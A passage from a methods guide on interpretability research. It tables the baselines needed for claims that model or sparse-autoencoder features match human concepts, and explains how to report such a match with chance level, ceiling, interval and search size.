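| A model gives the same answers as people | Agreement expected from how often each side gives each answer |
| A model fails on the same items as people | Overlap expected from both accuracies, with the highest κ they allow |
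| Two systems organise items in related ways | Shuffled items |
| They agree on details within a category | Items shuffled only within categories |
| Similarity grows with model size | Shuffled items for every model, with layers fixed in advance or the search repeated |
| A feature chosen in advance matches a concept | The score of a random feature that is active equally often |
| The best of many features matches a concept | The whole search repeated on shuffled labels, or new items |
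| Training the model produced the concept | The same analysis of a randomised model |
| Training the SAE isolated the concept | An SAE with random weights on the same trained model |
| Single units are special | Random rotations of the layer |
| A feature responds to the concept itself | Pairs of items that differ only in the concept |

One claim may need several of these comparisons. For example, "Training gave this model a feature for dogs" needs evidence that the match exceeds chance after correction for the search that found it, that a randomised model has no equally good match, and that the feature responds to the dog in pictures where only the dog changes.

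### How to report a match

Five pieces of information let a reader work out what a match is worth:

1. The raw score, with the measure, the number of items and the share that contain the concept.
2. The chance level, and whether it comes from a formula, shuffling or a random model.
3. The ceiling, such as how well a second annotator agrees with the labels.
4. An interval for the score, from resampling the items or a standard formula.
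5. The number of candidates searched, counting features, layers, concepts and cut-offs, and whether the final score comes from new items.

For the feature in the example, a full report could read: "The feature matched the labels on 80 of 100 new items, half of which contained the concept (95% interval 71 to 87). Chance agreement is 50 items, and a second annotator matched the labels on 95. The feature was the best of 73,728 features on a separate set of items." A reader can then calculate a corrected score of (80 − 50) / (95 − 50) = 0.67, or use a different baseline.
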